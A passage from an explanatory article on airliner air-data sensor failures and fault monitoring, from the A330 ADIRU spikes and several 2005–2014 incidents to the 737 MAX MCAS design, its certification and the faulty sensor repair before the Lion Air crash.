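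The ADIRU was harder to fix because nobody had found the exact cause of its failure. Many of the spikes occurred when the unit attached one parameter's label to another parameter's value, for example by sending an altitude as an angle of attack. The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, tried comparing the labels and values the unit should send with those it actually sent. This would have targeted the fault directly, but the company dropped the idea because it slowed the unit's high-frequency tasks in testing. The ATSB had recommended that units like this one check their results at each key stage of processing, and such checks can cause similar slowdowns.

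At Airbus's request, Northrop Grumman instead tightened an existing test, in which the unit sends a dummy value on its output lines and reads it back. Two consecutive failures now count as a fault, instead of three. Faults on two lines now shut down all transmissions from the affected part of the unit, whereas previously every line from that part had to fail. The old test had probably detected a brief problem on some of the lines when Flight 72's spikes began, but this produced only a maintenance message. The new version is more likely to stop a unit that fails in this way, but it still checks only the dummy value, so it can miss an altitude labelled as an angle of attack.

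## 2005–2014: readmitted, uncompared and outvoted sensors on other airliners

The spikes on Flight 72 got past the A330's monitors only because they followed an unusual pattern. On four other flights between 2005 and 2014, the false data was much simpler. One aircraft used an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier, another used a radio altimeter that read −8 feet, and two each had a pair of frozen angle-of-attack vanes. These errors lasted far longer than any normal confirmation time, but the monitors still accepted the false data as valid.

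### Malaysia Airlines Flight 124: a failed accelerometer returns

The Boeing 777 had a single ADIRU with built-in redundancy. It contained six gyroscopes, six accelerometers, four processors and three power supplies, all physically and electrically separate. Its software was supposed to detect a failed part and stop using it, so an airline could keep flying the aircraft and replace the unit at a convenient time. A smaller backup unit had its own gyroscopes and accelerometers.

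According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), accelerometer 5 in one of these ADIRUs failed in June 2001, and the software excluded it. Most failed accelerometers output zero, but this one could still produce a high reading. On 1 August 2005, as the aircraft climbed out of Perth towards Kuala Lumpur, accelerometer 6 failed too. The software excluded it, but at the same moment started using accelerometer 5 again.

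The unit's fault detection should have excluded accelerometer 5. The aircraft's maintenance computer had recorded the failure, but the ADIRU did not check that record when it started up. After a restart, the algorithm that chose sensors for the flight-control outputs no longer treated accelerometer 5 as failed. This had no effect until accelerometer 6 failed. The unit's groundspeed and position, which it also derived from acceleration, stayed correct throughout, so it had good acceleration data while it was sending out bad data flagged as valid.

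The aircraft was climbing through 36,571 feet at 271 knots when the ADIRU's vertical acceleration reading dropped from its normal value of about +1 g to −2.3 g in a fraction of a second. The autopilot's overspeed and stall protections activated together. The nose rose to about 18° and the rate of climb reached 10,560 feet per minute. The aircraft had slowed to about 170 knots when it levelled off at 41,480 feet. Its speed then fell to 158 knots, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The aircraft descended to about 37,000 feet. When the crew tried the autopilot again, the nose rose to 13° and the aircraft climbed to 39,000 feet. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

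On Flight 124, the 777's flight-control computers compared the ADIRU's accelerations with those from the backup unit and used a middle value, which reduced the first pitch-up and prevented a more severe upset. Boeing had included this check in case the ADIRU sent anomalous data. When analysis and testing during development indicated that such data could not occur, Boeing decided that the check was no longer necessary but kept it.

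Every version of the ADIRU's software contained the error. Other functions in version 3 happened to suppress it, but version 4, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier and so exposed the error. The A330's memorisation period was also an improvement that introduced a weakness elsewhere.

The manufacturers had tested the software against its specification, which did not include the sequence needed to produce the bad output: one accelerometer fails with a high output, the unit restarts, and a second accelerometer fails. Service experience would not have helped much either. The ADIRU's manufacturer found four other units with two failed accelerometers, but nobody had reported bad output from them because the failed accelerometers had not produced such high values.

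After the first failure, the unit logged a message for maintenance staff but did not alert the crew, because its design treated the failure as the loss of a spare. Boeing told the ATSB that airlines that removed a unit because of this message did so for economic reasons, not for safety. A processor failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, but neither produced a new kind of message. By the day of the flight, three of the unit's parts had failed, and the only sign was this type of maintenance message.

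The FAA issued an emergency directive on 29 August 2005 that required all 777 operators to return to version 3, where the error was present but harmless. Version 8, released in November, removed the error. This time, the manufacturer's tests included failing several parts and then restarting the unit. Boeing also advised airlines not to dispatch a 777 with the backup unit out of service, which they had previously been allowed to do. In December 2006, Boeing gave 777 crews a checklist for unreliable airspeed. Its other aircraft types already had one, but Boeing had relied on the 777's redundancy to make the checklist unnecessary.

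### Turkish Airlines Flight 1951: an altitude of minus 8 feet

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height above the ground by timing the reflection of a radio signal. The Boeing 737-800 has two. On the one Turkish Airlines flew from Istanbul to Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter. The autothrottle did not compare the two altimeters' readings, and it switched to the right altimeter only if the left one flagged its own data as faulty.

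The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reports that during the approach, the left altimeter sent a height of −8 feet with a validity flag of "normal". A working altimeter reads between −2 and −6 feet when a 737 is on the ground, so the aircraft could not have been at −8 feet. But the value was within the altimeter's design range, so it passed as valid. A lower limit of −6 feet would have caught this error but not every fault of this kind, because the same altimeter had also briefly read −6 feet.

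Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a landing mode that reduces the engines to idle. It does so when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended far enough and the aircraft is no longer flying to or holding a selected altitude. When the pilots started the final descent at 2,000 feet, the last condition was met and the autothrottle closed the throttles. Meanwhile, the autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which read correctly, and kept the aircraft on the glide path down to the runway by raising the nose as the speed dropped.

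The false height had set off several landing gear warnings, and the captain had remarked "radio altimeter" after the first. About 70 seconds before the stall warning, another pilot in the cockpit also mentioned an altimeter failure. However, the manuals did not explain that a fault in the left altimeter could make the autothrottle cut the power. The loss of thrust was easy to miss at first because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path. It had to slow down and descend, so the pilots would have expected idle thrust.

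The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, and the stick shaker activated 24 seconds later at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. The throttles were fully forward nine seconds after the stick shaker activated, but the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that a prompt and correct recovery would have saved the aircraft, so the accident would not have happened without both the false height and the crew's failure to watch the speed.

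### What Boeing and the regulators already knew

Turkish Airlines had been reporting radio altimeter problems to Boeing since 2001, including readings of −8 feet. Other airlines had them too. A forum for 737 operators, chaired by Boeing, discussed the problems in 2002 but dropped the subject that December without finding a solution. Airlines treated the problem as a technical nuisance and tried to keep moisture out of the antennas.

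In 2003, two aircraft of another airline entered the landing mode on approach, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, after altimeter readings of −7 and −8 feet. Boeing's Safety Review Board discussed both cases in June 2004. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that the fault was not a safety problem. It considered such an event very unlikely below 500 feet and thought pilots had enough warnings to step in. Earlier that year, Boeing had told airlines not to use the associated autothrottle for an approach if an altimeter was out of service before departure, but it gave pilots no equivalent instruction for a failure in flight.

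The FAA had a standing invitation to send an observer to these meetings. The Dutch Safety Board found that Boeing and the FAA had known for years that altimeter faults affected other systems. In its view, they should have recognised the safety problem in 2004.

Boeing's figures did look reassuring. From 1999 to 2008, the company received 46 reports of false radio heights that affected the automatic flight system, and seven of those involved the landing mode. The fleet flew about 44 million hours in that time, or about 6 million hours for each landing-mode report.

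Pilots' reports were a poor guide to how often the altimeters failed. Recorder data from the accident aircraft showed 148 false heights in 1,143 flights, or about one every 23 flight hours, and pilots had reported only a small fraction of them. Boeing estimated that the whole fleet had 456 unflagged false heights in 2008, or one every 17,500 hours. The accident aircraft's rate was about 750 times higher. Underreporting probably explains much of the difference, because other airlines' recorders also showed several times as many false heights as pilots had reported. The accident aircraft's recorder also showed that it had entered the landing mode too early on two other recent flights. Neither crew reported it, because the fault did not recur on the flight home or could not be reproduced on the ground.

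Dividing by all flight hours also understates the danger, because a false landing mode can occur only on approach. If an aircraft is vulnerable for five minutes of a two-hour flight, the rate per hour of exposure is 24 times the rate per flight hour. The Dutch Safety Board suggested that in cases like this, the risk be calculated over only the phase of flight when the failure can occur.

A partial remedy had existed since 2006, when new 737s got autothrottle software that entered the landing mode only if the two altimeters agreed to within 20 feet. Comparing two altimeters cannot reveal which is wrong, but the software did not have to identify the faulty one. If they disagreed, it could leave the power on, and the pilot could close the throttles by hand.

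About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had an autothrottle from a different manufacturer and could not use this software. Regulators had not required it even on aircraft that could use it. Investigators also found in tests that the comparison did not always prevent the autothrottle from wrongly entering landing mode. The newer autothrottle could act on heights flagged "no computed data", which its designers had intended it to ignore.

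Boeing sent the facts of the accident to all 737 operators on 4 March 2009, a week after the crash, and later said it would look into adding a comparison to the older autothrottle. The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing to make the altimeters more reliable, and asked the FAA and EASA to ensure that the autothrottle's response to false heights was corrected. Investigators never found out why the left altimeter read −8 feet, and the altimeter's computer still passed its built-in test after the crash.

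### XL Airways Germany Flight 888T: two vanes frozen near 4°

Comparing sensors would have helped on Flight 1951, but the Airbus A320 family already compared three angle-of-attack sensors. In November 2008, XL Airways Germany was about to return an A320 to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease that required a series of check flights. Three days before the flight, a maintenance company rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting the sensors. According to the aviation news service FlightGlobal's report on the French investigation, water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruise altitude.

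Angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, according to a case study by the aviation writer James Albright that quotes the investigators' report. Both angles were normal for cruise, and the crew noticed nothing. Later in the flight, at low altitude near Perpignan, the crew slowed the aircraft to check that the angle-of-attack protection worked. They kept slowing when it did not activate at the expected speed, according to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board.

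The vote among the three sensors, which should have caught the frozen vanes, could instead reject the working one. Suppose the true angle had risen to 12° as the aircraft slowed. The readings would then have been 4.2°, 3.8° and 12°, with a median of 4.2°. The frozen vanes differ from the median by 0° and 0.4°, and the working vane by 7.8°. With a threshold of 5°, the vote would reject the working vane.

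Comparing each reading with the mean does not help. The mean here is about 6.7°, so the frozen vanes differ from it by 2.5° and 2.9° and the working one by 5.3°. Whenever two sensors agree and a third does not, the third is twice as far from the mean as either of the others, so it always crosses the threshold first.

In this example, the average of vanes 1 and 2 stays at 4° whatever the aircraft does, so a computer that relies on that average won't lower the nose to prevent a stall. A false low reading is usually less dangerous than a false high one, but on this flight the crew was deliberately flying towards the stall to check that the protection worked.

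According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, the investigators' final report also drew attention to the crew's lack of training and experience in check flights and to the low altitude. Those were good reasons to change how airlines conduct check flights, but six years later another A320-family crew had two frozen vanes on an ordinary passenger flight and found no suitable procedure in their handbook.

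### Lufthansa Flight 1829: the same fault with the opposite effect

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. Angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 froze as the aircraft climbed through about 19,500 feet, where the air was at −35°C. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Interim Report BFU 6X014-14* (2015) records that the reading from vane 1 stuck at 4.2° and, about a minute later, the reading from vane 2 stuck at 4.6°. The frozen vanes had no effect at first.

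However, the angle at which the protection takes over falls as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. At Mach 0.675, the limit had fallen to 4.2°, below the 4.5° at which the computers' working value was stuck. With the autopilot on, the protection intervened only at one degree above the limit. The pilots saw the protected speed band on their display growing unusually fast. The co-pilot switched off the autopilot to lower the nose, and the protection took over immediately.

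With the protection active, the pilot's sidestick sets an angle of attack. On this flight, releasing the stick commanded 4.2° and holding it fully back commanded the maximum of 5.8°. The computers lowered the nose to bring the measured angle down from 4.5° to 4.2°, but the frozen vanes kept reading 4.5°, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The only way to stop this was to command at least 4.5°. If the stick's scale is linear, that initially took about a fifth of its backward travel.

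The aircraft sped up as it dived, which lowered both limits further, so the pilots had to pull harder to command the same 4.5°. The pitch went from 4.5° nose-up to 3.5° nose-down, and the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute when the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The pilots levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing some 4,000 feet. At Mach 0.79, they had to hold the stick two-thirds of the way back to stay level. At a higher Mach number, the maximum could have fallen below 4.5°, and even holding the stick fully back would not have stopped the dive. Airbus later warned operators of this.

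About a minute after the dive began, the vote rejected the air data from the third ADIRU, the only one with a working vane. The dive had probably contributed, because a faster aircraft needs a smaller angle of attack to stay level, so the true angle had moved further from the two frozen readings. If the third vane had read 1°, for instance, it would have been 3.2° from the median.

The maintenance system then wrongly identified angle-of-attack sensor 3 as faulty. Technicians on the ground suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off the third unit's air data. The crew switched it off, but nothing changed, and they turned it back on. The aircraft had also automatically sent the technicians all three angles. After looking at them, the technicians wrote at 08:52 that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. They had the same three readings used in the vote, but they also knew that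 the pilots had to pull constantly to stay level, which made no sense if the two matching vanes were right.

The crew switched off the second unit's air data at 08:59. The computers had already rejected the third unit's data by vote, so they reverted to alternate law, and the false protection ended after 55 minutes. The aircraft landed safely at its destination.

The two flights had nearly the same fault, but the aircraft and the protection limit moved in opposite directions:

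| | Flight 888T | Flight 1829 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen readings | 4.2° and 3.8° | 4.2° and 4.6° |
| What the aircraft did next | Slowed down | Climbed at a rising Mach number |
| True angle | Rose above the frozen readings | Stayed safe |
| Protection limit | Stayed above the frozen readings | Fell to the frozen readings |
| Effect | The protection did not activate in a real stall | The protection activated without a stall |

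On 8 December 2014, Airbus issued a procedure telling crews in this situation to switch off two of the three air data sources, which forces the aircraft into alternate law. This stops the false command but also disables a working protection system. Airbus described the procedure as provisional. EASA made it mandatory the next day, and Airbus and EASA also issued similar instructions for the A330 and A340.

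The FAA's emergency directive also required the procedure. The US Department of Transportation records that a later FAA rule superseded the directive and required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors and test the heating of others. The rule also superseded a 2013 order to replace the sensors' conical plates with flat ones. Better sensors make freezing less likely, but if two vanes freeze at similar angles, the same vote will still reject the third.

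### Three assumptions that failed

Fault monitoring on Flight 124 relied on faults staying recorded. But if every fault were recorded permanently, a brief disturbance would put a good sensor out of use until someone repaired it or cleared the fault. Later versions of the 777's software could therefore reinstate a part after a transient fault. The A330 never readmitted a unit's air data during the same flight, while Goupil and colleagues' method readmits a sensor only once it agrees with independent estimates, which is evidence of recovery that a restart does not provide.

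On Flight 1951, the monitor accepted an incorrect height because it was plausible. The altimeter's flag and range check could show only that the altimeter had detected no fault in itself. The autothrottle required no other check, although a second altimeter on board had the correct height. Boeing also made MCAS on the 737 MAX depend on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

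The A320 family's vote relied on sensors failing independently. On Flight 1829, two vanes froze within a minute of each other, which would almost never happen if their failures were independent. On Flight 888T, a single wash disabled two vanes. A fourth vane of the same design might not have helped, since the same water or cold could have frozen it too.

A frozen vane's reading stays constant, while a working vane keeps moving with the air and the aircraft, so a freeze can be detected without comparing the vane to other sensors. After Flight 1829, the BFU received analyses in which operators had searched their stored flight data for this pattern to see how often individual sensors had frozen. A similar check in flight could catch two or even three frozen vanes. Its designers would have to choose how long a reading may stay constant in smooth air before it counts as suspect, and the check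 could miss a jammed vane that still moves slightly.

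## 2011–2017: how the 737 MAX came to trust one angle-of-attack sensor

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It instead fitted larger, more efficient engines to the existing 737 and called the result the 737 MAX. The old engines had only 17 inches of ground clearance, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher.

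At high angles of attack, the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further. Pilots noticed this in the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which they tighten a fast turn by pulling back on the control column. Regulations require the force on the column to change smoothly, but on the MAX it slackened as the pilot pulled. Boeing first tried small metal fins on the wings. When these were not enough, it added MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

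MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser's angle to trim the aircraft, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces along the stabiliser's rear edge. At a high angle of attack, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down, which restores the missing resistance by making the pilot pull harder on the column.

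### What MCAS did with a false reading

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and helped with the inquiries into both MAX crashes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked on the aircraft Boeing delivered:

1. MCAS could act only when the flaps were fully retracted and the autopilot was off.
2. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on the Mach number, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down. One command could move it by up to 2.5°, which took about ten seconds.
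3. Once the angle of attack fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back to where it had started.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the angle of attack was still too high five seconds after they had finished trimming, MCAS issued a new command.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, and two flight-control computers, each of which used only the vane on its own side. MCAS alternated between the two sides from flight to flight and never compared their readings.

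If the vane in use reads 20° too high, lowering the nose does not bring the reading below the threshold, so MCAS never moves the stabiliser back. Each time the pilots trim the nose up, they also start the five-second count to the next command. If they reverse only 1.5° of every 2.5° command, the stabiliser ends each cycle 1° further nose-down. After three cycles, or about a minute, it has moved 3°, more than a single command allows. Pilots who reverse the full 2.5° each time can keep flying, but the commands continue until they cut the power to the stabiliser's trim motor.

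### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended it:

| | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | High only | High and low |
| Load factor | Had to exceed a set value | No condition |
| Largest stabiliser movement per command | 0.6° | 2.5° |

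Load factor is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's weight. It is about 1 in level flight or a steady climb and 2 in a level turn at 60° of bank. A slow, straight approach to a stall also has a load factor of about 1, so MCAS could not help there while it required a high load factor. The stabiliser also has to move further at low speed because the force on the tail varies with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, it must move about four times as far for the same effect.

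The load-factor condition had confined MCAS to its intended manoeuvre and given some protection against a bad vane. A false angle of attack in an ordinary climb could not trigger the first version, because the load factor would have been too low. After the redesign, a single false reading was enough to trigger MCAS whenever the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, and its command could be four times as large.

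An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), wrote in the covering letter to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that MCAS had grown from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one. The panel asked whether poor communication had kept people from examining this change properly. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

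Boeing already had a more cautious version of MCAS on the KC-46, a military tanker based on the 767. That version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column.

### Why one sensor was acceptable

Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. For normal flight, it classed a false activation with the maximum stabiliser movement MCAS could command as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing repeated the assessment in a simulator after the redesign and kept the same class.

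The rule against single failures therefore did not apply, and false activations could occur as often as once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft by November 2018. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size could have seven or eight false activations a year and stay within the limit.

False activations were acceptable only if the pilots could deal with them. If false activations occurred at the highest rate allowed for a major condition, crews could mishandle no more than one in 10,000 without exceeding the one-in-a-billion limit on crashes. The pilots effectively served as the monitor for the angle-of-attack sensor, and Boeing had much less evidence of their reliability than engineers normally require for a computer.

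Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving and trim against it at once, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a fault for which they already had a procedure, and switch off the trim motor. It expected them to respond within about four seconds. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them on all its models. The JATR could find no studies that supported the guidance on reaction times.

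In Boeing simulator tests in November 2012, two of the company's pilots tried to stop a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn. One reacted in about four seconds, with help from the other crew member. The second pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic because the aircraft was by then going too fast to recover. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume that some pilots would be too slow and class the failure as catastrophic. Boeing classed the failure during this manoeuvre as "hazardous", provided that the pilots had training and worked together.

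A wind-up turn is far more demanding than a normal climb, and one ten-second reaction cannot show how often airline pilots would be slow to respond. But Boeing had tested very few pilots, and they knew the aircraft well. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA about it.

The tests also left out most of the effects of a bad sensor, because Boeing moved the simulator's stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false angle of attack. The pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but had no other warnings to deal with. On a real MAX, a false high reading also sets off the stick shaker and produces warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Each of these could lead a crew towards a different checklist. Unlike an ordinary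 stabiliser runaway, MCAS also stops after about ten seconds and starts again only after the pilots have trimmed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect the pilots' response.

### The engineers who asked about a bad sensor

Democratic staff wrote the Committee's report, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's account of the engineers' doubts comes largely from Boeing's own emails and meeting notes.

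In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor or did "some checking". In June 2016, after a test pilot had found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That may have been true if the reading was flagged as invalid, but a vane stuck at the wrong angle can produce a reading flagged as valid.

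A few days later, another employee wrote that the repeated commands were not a safety problem, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and eventually end up badly out of trim. On 22 June, participants in a meeting discussed what would happen if a sensor failed high. They decided that no redesign was necessary, because other systems such as the stick shaker would also react and MCAS's effect was small by comparison. But the warnings from those systems would make it harder for a crew to recognise what MCAS was doing.

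Boeing later told the House committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation from a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could manage it with familiar techniques. Boeing had judged several activations to be no worse than one. After the first crash, Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not correct.

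In 2004, Boeing had similarly relied on pilots to deal with false readings from the 737's radio altimeters. The crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 in 2009, before Boeing launched the MAX, was strong evidence against relying on pilots in this way.

More than two years before the first MAX crash, Boeing's engineers identified the relevant fault, an angle-of-attack vane that fails and reads too high. They misjudged its consequences, and so saw no need to compare the vanes. Airbus did compare the A330's three sensors but overlooked an unusual pattern of spikes, which was much harder to foresee than the fault on the MAX. A model checker would have found the MAX's weakness at the first false reading, but only if Boeing had required MCAS to withstand a faulty sensor.

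MCAS could have stopped acting whenever the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. Like the autothrottle on Flight 1951, it did not have to identify which sensor was wrong. According to notes from a 2014 Boeing meeting, the loss of MCAS was rated "minor" if the pilots received a warning and "major" if they did not. False activation was also classed as major, so switching MCAS off was rated no worse than letting it activate falsely, even if the pilots received no warning.

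### An alert that most aircraft could not display

The MAX did compare its two vanes for a pilot alert that had no effect on MCAS. If the vanes' readings differed by more than 10° for more than ten seconds, the pilots' displays were supposed to show "AOA disagree". If a vane failed with the flaps already up, MCAS could complete its first command by the time the alert appeared.

The alert was standard on every MAX, but because of a software repair it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. In May 2015, Boeing found that the alert could appear even when one side had no valid angle of attack to compare. The display supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, fixed this in July by making the software show the alert only when the angle-of-attack indicator was also showing. The indicator was an optional dial that most airlines had not bought, so their aircraft could no longer show the alert. Boeing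 had told Collins in November 2014 not to link the two features. When Boeing tested the repair, it confirmed that the original problem was gone but did not notice the new one.

Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered airline service. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a manual it produced for Lion Air in August 2018 still described a working alert. By the time of the first crash, about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert.

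Boeing maintains that the alert only supplied extra information and was never meant to prompt a specific action by the crew. The FAA agreed that safety rules did not require the alert, but said it had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design. Boeing's argument is reasonable for the alert in isolation, but on the MAX, pilots were the only safeguard against a false angle of attack, and this was the one warning that would have shown them directly that the vanes disagreed. Boeing acknowledged that the alert would help crews understand the other effects of a failed sensor.

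### Certification

Boeing applied for certification of the first MAX model in June 2012 as a change to the existing 737. Under the rules for modified aircraft, the FAA had to assess only the changed parts and anything they affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found that the FAA had followed these rules. It also found that the rules worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover the combined effect of many changes, or how new systems interacted with old ones and with the crew.

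The FAA also delegates much of its certification work to authorised employees of the manufacturer. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It originally kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but handed both to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the 737's speed trim system. They warned in their notes that calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, a few hours after senior managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

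Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described the system to the FAA as new and had reported its extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The JATR's findings are compatible with much of this. It found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that separate groups had received the information in fragments. Boeing had also not updated some certification documents to include the low-speed function. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on matters that needed special attention during the MAX's certification, but none was specifically about MCAS. The JATR thought that a paper on MCAS would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

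The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. After the first crash, it reviewed how Boeing had certified MCAS and found gaps in the information it had received, but its draft report identified no rule violations. The JATR warned that as aircraft systems become more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe. It recommended that manufacturers remove or reduce hazards through design where possible, and rely as little as they can on pilots to prevent accidents.

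## 2018–2019: the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines accidents

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a 737 MAX that was less than three months old. The old sensor had a coil whose circuit broke below about 60°C. When this happened, the aircraft's monitoring flagged the sensor's data as invalid and removed speed and altitude from the captain's display. The new sensor read about 21° too high, but the monitoring accepted its data as valid. The aircraft crashed on its second flight with this sensor, killing all 189 people on board.

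### From the repair shop to the aircraft

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport accident investigators, traces the replacement sensor's history. Malindo Air had removed it from an older 737 in August 2017. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, fitted a new vane and approved the sensor for service that November. The sensor then spent most of a year in storage.

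Inside the sensor, two resolvers convert the rotation of the vane's shaft into electrical signals, one for the ADIRU and one for the stall-warning computer. Fitting a new vane disconnects both resolvers from the shaft, so the technician has to realign them by locking the vane at its zero position and turning each resolver until a meter reads 45°.

The sensor's manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, specified a meter for this job but allowed equivalents. Xtra used a different model, which the local FAA office had accepted. This meter had a "relative" mode that the manufacturer's procedure did not mention. When someone turns that mode on, the meter sets the current angle to zero and measures all later angles from it.

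In December 2018, investigators tried this on a new sensor of the same type. They set a resolver to 25°, switched the meter to relative mode and followed the normal alignment procedure. When the meter showed 45°, the resolver was at 70°. Both resolvers had the same 25° error, and the shop's final tests did not reveal it because they used the same meter in the same mode.

An offset of 21° would have produced the Lion Air error in the same way. Searchers never identified any part of the accident sensor, so nobody could confirm this directly. Collins repeated the demonstration in February 2019 and got the same result.

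### The checks after the repair

The maintenance manual required a test after installation. The engineer in Denpasar did not have the recommended equipment and used the manual's alternative, which is to hold the vane at its centre and at both ends of its travel and read the angle on the stall-warning computer. The engineer recorded none of the readings. The engineer later gave the investigators photographs, but one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and those of the stall-warning computer came from another aircraft.

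Boeing and the NTSB then ran the alternative test on a sensor with a known bias of about 33°. At the centre position, the computer showed −31.9°, but the manual allowed at most 5° either side of zero. At one end of the vane's travel the reading was again about 32° out, and at the other end the computer flagged the sensor as invalid. A bias of 21° is also far outside the tolerance, so the test would have detected the fault if the engineer had performed it properly.

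The engineer also ran the aircraft's built-in test, which reported no current faults. The ADIRU and the stall-warning computer each monitored their own resolver for electrical faults, and this sensor had none. Comparing the two resolvers, as the A330's ADIRU did, would not have revealed the problem either, because both had the same error.

### Why a constant bias is hard to detect

The faulty sensor sends the true angle plus a constant 21°. The constant does not affect the reading's rate of change, so a limit on that rate cannot distinguish the faulty vane from a healthy one. A test for a frozen vane also misses the fault, because the reading still changes with the airflow.

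A range check does little better. If the true angle varies between 1° and 10° during a flight, a sensor that reads 21° too high sends values between 22° and 31°. A limit low enough to reject these values would also reject correct readings from an aircraft close to a stall, which are the readings that should trigger stall warnings and MCAS.

Detecting a bias therefore requires comparing the reading with another source, most obviously the other vane. Pitch and flight path would also have worked, because in still air with the wings level, angle of attack is pitch minus the angle of climb. An aircraft flying level at 280 knots with its nose 4° up has an angle of attack of 4°. At that speed and pitch, a reading of 25° would mean that the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute, which the altimeters would contradict.

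The vane readings can also be checked during the takeoff roll, because the wing's angle to the air is almost fixed while all the wheels are on the runway. On the accident flight, the recorder already showed the 21° difference between the vanes at 80 knots, with the aircraft still on the runway.

The MAX did compare some values that it calculated from the vanes. Its ADIRUs used angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's readings were 10 to 15 knots and 200 to 500 feet lower than the first officer's. The displays warned the pilots about both differences. A Boeing software error had disabled the "AOA disagree" alert on Lion Air's aircraft, so no warning identified the bad vane as the cause.

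### 28 October: the flight that landed

The aircraft left Denpasar for Jakarta that evening as Flight 43, with 182 passengers. An off-duty pilot qualified on the MAX sat in the cockpit's spare seat. The stick shaker activated just after takeoff and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The captain, who knew about the new sensor, compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument, concluded that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer.

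Once the flaps were up, MCAS began moving the stabiliser. The off-duty pilot warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold. The captain treated this as a runaway stabiliser and cut the power to the trim motor. When he restored it a few minutes later, the nose-down movement resumed almost immediately, so he cut the power again. The crew used the manual trim wheel for the rest of the flight.

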